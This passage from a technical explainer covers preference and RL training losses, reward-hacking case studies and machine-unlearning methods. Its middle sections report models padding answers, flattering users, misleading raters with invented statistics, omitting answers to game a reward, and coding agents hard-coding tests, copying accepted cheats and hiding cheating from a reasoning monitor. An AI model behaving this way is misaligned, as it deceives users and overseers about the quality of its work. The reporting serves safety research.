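To show how unseen responses gain probability, they considered a prompt with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one marking the first response as better than the second and the other marking it as worse. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% are therefore optimal, but so are 1%, 1% and 98%, even though the third response was never compared with another. This kind of shift can also happen without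 contradictory labels. In a small simulated task with a single preference, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### What PPO's clipped formula approximates

Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself generates, so a bad response that becomes common can receive a low score. But it also needs a surrogate for each update. The quantity that PPO approximates is the policy gradient, the slope of the average reward:

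∇J = E[Σ A_t ∇ log π(o_t | q, o_<t)], summed over the tokens of a response

Here q is the question, o_t is the token at position t, o_<t is the response so far, and A_t is the token's advantage. PPO maximizes

E[Σ min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)]

where r_t is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Before clipping applies, the slope of each term is r_t A_t ∇ log π. The surrogate has exactly the right slope only at the start of an update, when r_t is 1.

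The ratio r_t can still move outside the clipping limits. If A_t is −2 and other updates have already raised r_t to 1.5, the unclipped value is −3.0 and the clipped value is −2.4. PPO uses the lower value, −3.0, so the gradient still pushes the probability down.

### Why GRPO favors long wrong answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, replaces PPO's learned estimate of the advantage with a comparison among several responses to the same question. If response i earns reward R_i, all its tokens get the advantage

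A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO then averages the clipped terms over each response's tokens, whereas PPO's formula sums them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division by length creates a bias. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000, so training discourages the longer answer one-tenth as strongly. Training also reinforces shorter correct answers more strongly than longer ones.

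Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias, toward questions that are very easy or very hard. If 32 of 64 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is correct, it is about 0.12, so the formula gives that question about four times as much weight.

Five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried this step over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every training text has the same length.

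Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Developers had often read longer responses as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but some of the added length may have come from the formula.

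The size of the bias varies. In *R²PO* (2026), the average length of wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO rose only 5% on 100 grade-school problems, from 281 tokens early in training to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar bias with a method related to supervised fine-tuning. Training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

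GRPO can also make a correct answer less likely, or barely more likely, as training pushes down the probability of wrong answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) calls this lazy likelihood displacement, and *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links it to training collapse in AI agents that use search tools. The effect is stronger when the wrong answers are improbable or have embeddings similar to those of the correct ones, much as in DPO.

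One possible remedy is to ignore wrong answers, but they may help the model explore. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) instead recommends reducing the influence of the tokens in wrong answers that harm correct answers.

### KL penalties with the wrong slope

Developers can't compute a KL penalty over all possible responses, so they estimate the divergence from samples. For a sampled response y, let ρ be π(y)/π_ref(y). Three common estimates are

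- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the true divergence, and k3 usually varies less between samples. However, Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient. The average depends on both the value computed for each response and which responses the model samples. When a developer adds the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates only the value.

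The gradient of k1 is then zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The gradient of k3 is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. The gradient of k2 is correct, although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

For the earlier model that originally refused a borderline request 90% of the time, the table shows the average slope of each penalty with respect to the new refusal rate. A negative slope means that refusing more often would reduce the penalty.

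| New refusal rate | Correct slope, also k2 | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −0.46 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 50% | −2.20 | 0 | −1.60 |
| 1% | −6.79 | 0 | −89.9 |

Near the reference model, k3 is a reasonable approximation. Farther away, it can be much too strong, as in the last row, or much too weak. If training raises the probability of a kind of response from one in a million to 10%, the true divergence is about 1.06, but swapping the distributions gives 0.11. A penalty of this kind does little to prevent a model from learning a rare behavior that a faulty reward model overrates.

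The experiments by Tang and Munos fit this pattern. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and it stayed close to the reference, k3 and the correct slope gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. When they trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter model, the correct slope steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it only slightly. Accounting for how each token affects later ones reduced the divergence even faster.

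Developers can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, so that reinforcement learning accounts for which responses the model samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared both placements. With k1 in the reward, the slope was correct and training was stable. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed. GRPO's usual choice, k3 in the loss, was stable but performed worse than k1 in the reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%, so the gain wasn't consistently larger outside the training domain.

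The stability of k3 may not carry over to other kinds of model. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), k3 caused severe instability in models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, while k2 remained stable. A likely cause is the term 1/ρ, which can become very large when computed for a whole response.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the slope of k2, which corrects the error when the samples come from the current model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, nearly every GRPO implementation still puts k3 in the loss. The guide also warns that the same training recipe gives different results in different software libraries, because they average the loss over tokens differently by default.

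## What models learned from imperfect rewards: length, flattery, false confidence and gamed tests

Language models trained with imperfect rewards have learned to pad their answers, agree with users who are wrong, and write code that passes tests without solving the problem. In the best-documented cases, researchers or developers have described what they rewarded, what the model learned from it, and how they noticed.

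### Longer answers

Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences want more helpful answers and use a reward model's score as the surrogate for helpfulness. As the score rises, answers usually get longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in score came from length. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three sets of preference data: WebGPT, which contains people's ratings of answers to general questions; Stack, which uses upvotes on answers to technical questions; and RLCD, which contains computer-generated conversations.

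They grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared each group's rewards before and after training. Suppose short answers always score 1 and long ones always score 2. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8 entirely because of length, since neither group's score has improved.

| Data | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, trained on the reward model | Win rate, trained on length alone |
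|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, then 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, then 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, then 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates show how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only how close an answer is to a target length L:

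reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This formula has no term for quality, yet training on it produced nearly the same win rates. Longer answers alone did not produce them, however. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length won 56% of the time with answers that averaged only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add detail instead.

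Removing the length bias from the reward model was difficult. Balancing the WebGPT data by length lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the original reward model had learned little apart from length. GRPO's formula also adds its own bias toward long wrong answers, which a better reward model can't remove.

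Evaluators had more success removing the effect of length from their scores. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

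Their correction fits a formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, φ is the judge's sensitivity to length, and σ turns the total into a probability. The corrected win rate is the formula's prediction with d set to 0. Suppose φ is 1, the other terms are 0, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is then 68% before correction and 50% after.

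With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers climbed 20 places, and the models that fell the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

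Some reward models now have the opposite bias and favor short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. Four were more accurate when the correct solution was the shorter one. A model from AllenAI had the largest gap, choosing correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was shorter and 56.2% when it was longer.

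Penalizing length can also make a model more confident while it becomes less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the confidence expressed in the model's answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the drop. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages caveats, and reward models tend to score answers without caveats as more confident. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that measured the confidence expressed in the trained model's own answers.

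### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI wanted answers that were correct, helpful, safe and likable, and it used a weighted combination of several reward signals as the surrogate. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

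Adding a reasonable signal can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The primary signal alone favors the honest answer, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.65. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

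OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it was a poor check on that change. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

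OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

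Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ratings may favor agreement because people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens when users rate a chatbot's answers. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

They worked out what happens when a reward favors agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. Agreeing answers score 1.0, corrections score 0.5, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. Ideal training then raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the scores are swapped, the rate falls to 8%. In the first case, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every agreeing answer would keep the rate at 20%. This correction requires a program that detects agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that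 program's errors too.

Flattery can also depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle encourage flattery. But when they trained models with a length penalty, flattery did not change significantly.

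### Wrong answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program a model wrote.

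The goal in both tasks was a correct answer. For the questions, the surrogate was one of two reward models, trained either on ratings from a similar task or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, it was passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this second surrogate because the students in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

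| Surrogate | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

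The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and selected quotations, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read. One passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. Wen and colleagues could see the problem only because they had answer keys. A detector based on a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code on purpose, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

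The evidence is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claims, though they acknowledge in their blog post that they have only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings. The original experiments therefore show that models trained on a badly flawed reward became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect.

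### Legal responses without an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded Qwen3-8B for the appearance of legal expertise, although their goal was correct answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Their surrogate was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3). They measured each feature relative to the starting model and capped its contribution. During GRPO training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The table shows the results on 320 questions.

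| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a final answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers among those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 0.43 because most responses no longer contained an answer, not because the model became confidently wrong. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. But the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably ended before the model reached its answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The model was more accurate when it did answer, but that result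 is based on only about 35 responses.

Two of Sahoo and Shenk's warning measures failed. A score for how lawyerly a response looked depended almost entirely on length. It rose close to its maximum and stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A check on citation format accepted all 12 case names they extracted from one set of responses, but it could not show whether the cases existed. Sahoo and Shenk propose asking for the answer first, capping the reward for length and adding a reward for correctness. They calculate that a correct answer would need to earn about 2 extra points before a bare "Answer: Yes" could compete with a long response. They have not tested these changes, and their results come from a single training run with a reward they wrote by hand.

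### Code that passes the tests without solving the task

Developers want coding models to write programs that solve the problem, and the usual surrogate for this is passing a set of automated tests. A model can pass by writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected output, by editing the test files, or by exploiting the grading program. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimized heavily for it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its reasoning.

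*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by researchers at Anthropic in November 2025, reported that cheating on tests can also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. According to Lamparth and colleagues' description of one finding, safety training worked on prompts like those used in the training, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore have concluded that the training had worked.

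Vaid studied whether cheating spreads between agents without further training. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code for specific test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The system accepted any program that passed all the visible tests, including the faulty test.

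Vaid ran 20,111 agents across 17 experiments, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives results for that model from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
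| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw the cheats also cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the test from a cheat even if it was rejected. If it was accepted, they may also infer that the system permits it, and many agents gave this as their reason for copying it.

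Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbors, and no program had a label. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

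Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. Vaid therefore recommends accepting programs only after they pass hidden tests. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often agents copy cheats in real use.

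### A flawed reward, an unstated goal or too much optimization

These failures could have arisen because the reward was wrong, because nobody made the goal clear, or because training optimized too strongly for a reward that was adequate under moderate optimization. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues combine several causes. They argue that a single score can't capture everything people value and that strong optimization leads models to the answers the score overrates. They add that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots.

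Experiments that change only the reward give the clearest evidence that a flawed reward matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of their surrogates, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled raters far less often. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported could affect this comparison too. Lamparth and colleagues also ran the same training without the length penalty. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

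Shapira and colleagues tested how the effect of optimizing a reward depends on which answers the reward favors. For prompts containing a false belief, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then optimized the reward more strongly by increasing the number of candidates in best-of-n selection. Flattery increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on those where it favored correction.

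Reducing optimization also did not stop models from gaining reward mainly through length. Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which cut the reward gain on WebGPT from 0.82 to 0.20. But length still accounted for about 85% of the smaller gain, and on RLCD its share rose from 73% to 81%. In the legal study, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run. These rewards were misleading from early on. Too much optimization is a better explanation when quality first rises and then falls, as in the experiments with gold reward models, or when a model starts to hide its cheating only under strong training.

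People had stated the goal in several of these cases, so an unstated goal explains little here. OpenAI's written principles for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Sahoo and Shenk's instructions required a final yes or no, but their reward did not depend on one. Vaid showed all the agents the rule against cheating. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they also read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams with an empty record and no such statement.

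The models' weights were fixed, so neither a new reward nor further optimization can explain that difference. Earlier training may explain why models responded so differently to the same situation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But its developer's training does not always prevent cheating. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

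## Unlearning losses and what they do instead of forgetting

Developers who want a language model to forget something usually take the finished model and train it further. Ideally, they would train it to behave like the reference model, which has never seen the forget set. If π_θ is the model in training and π_r is the reference model, the ideal loss is

E[KL(π_r(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x))], averaged over prompts x related to the forget set and the retain set

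*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the term retrain equivalence for a close match between the two models. Developers can't compute the loss because they don't have π_r. Most methods instead pursue a simpler aim, such as making the forget set less likely, training the model to give a stock reply, or scrambling its internal activations. For a large model, revisiting even a small part of the retain set can take too much compute, so some methods use gradients from the forget set alone.

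Researchers can check unlearning results on small benchmarks. TOFU, the most common one, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the model learned about the authors in a short round of fine-tuning, training a reference model on only the other authors takes little compute. The reference model doesn't know the forgotten authors, but it has learned what answers in this dataset look like, so it tends to answer questions about them fluently but with wrong details.

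### Gradient ascent and catastrophic collapse

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Equivalently, it minimizes

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y | x)], averaged over prompts x and answers y in the forget set

Minimizing the log-probability of the examples to be forgotten is meant to undo what the model learned from them. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely.

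Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on examples that the model has already forgotten. In a softmax classifier, the slope of this loss with respect to the correct answer's logit is 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability. The slope rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. In ordinary training, the slope has the same size but the opposite sign, so it shrinks toward zero as the model learns the answer.

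In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2 7B forget 5% of TOFU's authors. The model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a result they named catastrophic collapse. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model's behavior on the forget set matches the reference model's, improved briefly and then fell too, because gibberish doesn't match the reference model's fluent answers.

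Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues counted values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply, even with an added loss on the retain set. Forget quality never reached 0.05 on the larger tasks. A developer could stop training at the peak, but its timing varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

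Gradient ascent also damages a model's general knowledge when used to remove real hazardous knowledge. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) applied it to Zephyr-7B and tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Average accuracy fell from 54.6% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell, from 58.5% to 40.8%.

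### How NPO weakens the push

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each answer in the forget set as the rejected response in a DPO pair and leaves out the preferred response. Let r be the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × E[log(1 + r^β)]

To get the gradient, differentiate log(1 + r^β), which gives β r^β ∇log r / (1 + r^β). The original model is fixed, so ∇log r equals ∇log π_θ(y | x), and the β cancels:

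∇L_NPO = E[W × ∇log π_θ(y | x)], where W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1. NPO also starts at W = 1, because r is 1 before training, but W shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability. If β is 1, W is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. If β is 0.1, r^β is 0.79 and W is about 0.89, so NPO's gradient is still almost as large as gradient ascent's. As β approaches zero, the two methods become identical.

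A small β has more effect on long answers, because r is a ratio of whole-answer probabilities. If training halves the probability of each of 50 tokens, r is about 10⁻¹⁵, and with β = 0.1, W is about 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO combined with a retain loss was the only method they tested that reached meaningful forget quality on the 10% task while largely preserving usefulness. With a heavier weight on the retain loss, it also worked when the model had to forget 50% or 90% of the authors.

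Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and usefulness, but a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model's answers resemble the reference model's fluent mistakes.

A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

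### Training a stock reply

Another approach replaces the answers in the forget set with a refusal and trains on those:

L_refusal = −E[log π_θ("I don't know" | x)]

Developers can also use DPO, with the refusal as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. Both losses train the model toward a specific response, which avoids gibberish. But Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

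A developer may want the model to refuse if the aim is only to keep certain text out of its answers. On TOFU, though, a model that refuses is a poor match for the reference model, because nothing in particular would lead the reference model to refuse.

### RMU and its random target

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of its answers. The loss is

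L_RMU = α_f × E‖z_f − cu‖² + α_r × E‖z_r − z_r,orig‖²

Here z_f and z_r are the activations at one layer for text from the forget set and the retain set, and z_r,orig is the original model's activation for the same retain text. The vector u is a random vector of length 1 that the developer chooses once, and c sets how far along u the forget-set activations should go. Later layers then receive little useful information about the forgotten topic.

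*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the first term into two parts, the distance from the average activation to cu and the spread of the activations around that average. For example, if two activations are the numbers 1 and 3 and the target is 10, the average squared distance to the target is 65, of which 64 comes from the distance between their average and the target and 1 comes from their spread. The loss therefore reaches zero only if every activation lands on the same point. A model that should forget the occupations of an author's parents could then no longer distinguish the question about the father from the one about the mother, whereas the reference model would distinguish them and guess an occupation for each.

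The random target lowers accuracy on harmless questions that contain a term from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had unlearned the WMDP topics on general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In each question, one wrong option was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23% for RMU and two variants and 43% for methods based on NPO, SimNPO and DPO, so the problem isn't limited to random targets.

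Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor because training has taught the model to respond to certain words with disrupted activations wherever those words appear. A larger c made the problem worse for RMU. Adding a little random noise during training to the activations that the model should preserve recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants, and about half for the other methods.

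The choice of vector also matters in other ways. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept inside the model, and pushed the forget-set activations in that direction. The table shows some of the results for Zephyr-7B.

| Measure | Original model | Random vector | Truthfulness vector | Positive-sentiment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
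| WMDP accuracy | 54.4% | 25–26% | 28.2% | 26.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 58.4% | 56% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% | – |
| Negative sentences labelled as negative | 82.5% | 77.1% | – | 43.9% |

These models score nearly the same on WMDP and MMLU, the usual tests of forgetting and general knowledge. But one had become more truthful on a separate test, and another mislabeled most negative sentences. A developer who ran only the usual tests would miss both changes. Dang and colleagues think such changes could be misused, but could also give unlearned models useful behavior.

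### Why suppression overshoots

Gradient ascent and NPO have no natural stopping point. Suppose the reference model would give a forgotten answer one-tenth of its original probability. A model that reaches this level has forgotten the right amount, but its loss can still fall. NPO's gradient is smaller at that point than gradient ascent's, but it isn't zero. NPO's loss has a lower bound of zero, which it approaches only as the answer's probability approaches zero.

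How much the model forgets depends on how long the developer trains it and at what learning rate. Luong and Chen (2026) measured this in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 5% of TOFU's authors at five learning rates. Their metric, privacy leakage, tests how familiar the forget set looks to the model compared with text it has never seen. It is close to −100 before unlearning and 0 for the reference model. A positive value means the forget set looks less familiar than unseen text.

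| Method | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| RMU | −98 | −41 | +50 | +50 | +46 |
| WGA, a reweighted form of gradient ascent | −100 | −94 | −28 | +36 | +54 |
| SimNPO | −100 | −100 | −99 | −99 | −95 |

At the benchmark's default learning rate of 0.00001, all four methods forgot too little. Doubling the rate took RMU far past the reference model, while SimNPO never came close to it at any learning rate tested. NPO came within 8 points of the reference at one setting, but its loss doesn't identify that setting, and a developer can't use privacy leakage to find it without a reference model.

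Forgetting too much can defeat the purpose of unlearning when the data are private. If a model assigns one person's records a far lower probability than records it was not trained on, an attacker can infer that someone deliberately removed that person's records.

Common scores can hide the problem because they continue to rise as a model forgets more. Luong and Chen combined forgetting and usefulness into one score. The reference model scored 0.641, while WGA scored 0.692 at the highest learning rate, where its privacy leakage was +54. A developer who chose the highest-scoring setting would have chosen the one furthest past the reference.

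The models' answers show a similar pattern. For half of the authors each model was supposed to forget, Luong and Chen measured how much of the correct answers' wording it reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.83. The reference model scored 0.37, since even a wrong answer shares many words with the right one. At a learning rate of 0.00002, NPO scored 0.29, DPO with refusals 0.15, RMU 0.12 and gradient ascent 0.00. All four scored below the reference model, which would count as better forgetting only if the goal were to avoid the original wording altogether.

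### Restoring the earlier predictions

Restoration methods try to make the model predict what it would have predicted before it learned the forget set. KL reversion trains the model to match an earlier checkpoint's predictions on forget-set prompts and the current model's predictions on retain-set prompts. It has a stopping point, because its loss is lowest when the predictions match. Another method trains a copy of the earlier checkpoint on the forget set alone and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the current model.

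*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) compared restoration methods with two suppression methods, gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with a retain loss. On TOFU, restoration ended at a KL divergence of about 0.1 from the retrained reference, and suppression at 0.7 to 1.2. Yang and Yeung also taught nine small models invented facts, so that they could train a matching reference for each. On these models, the divergence was about 2 to 4 for restoration and 5 to 7 for suppression, even after they tried 32 combinations of settings for suppression.

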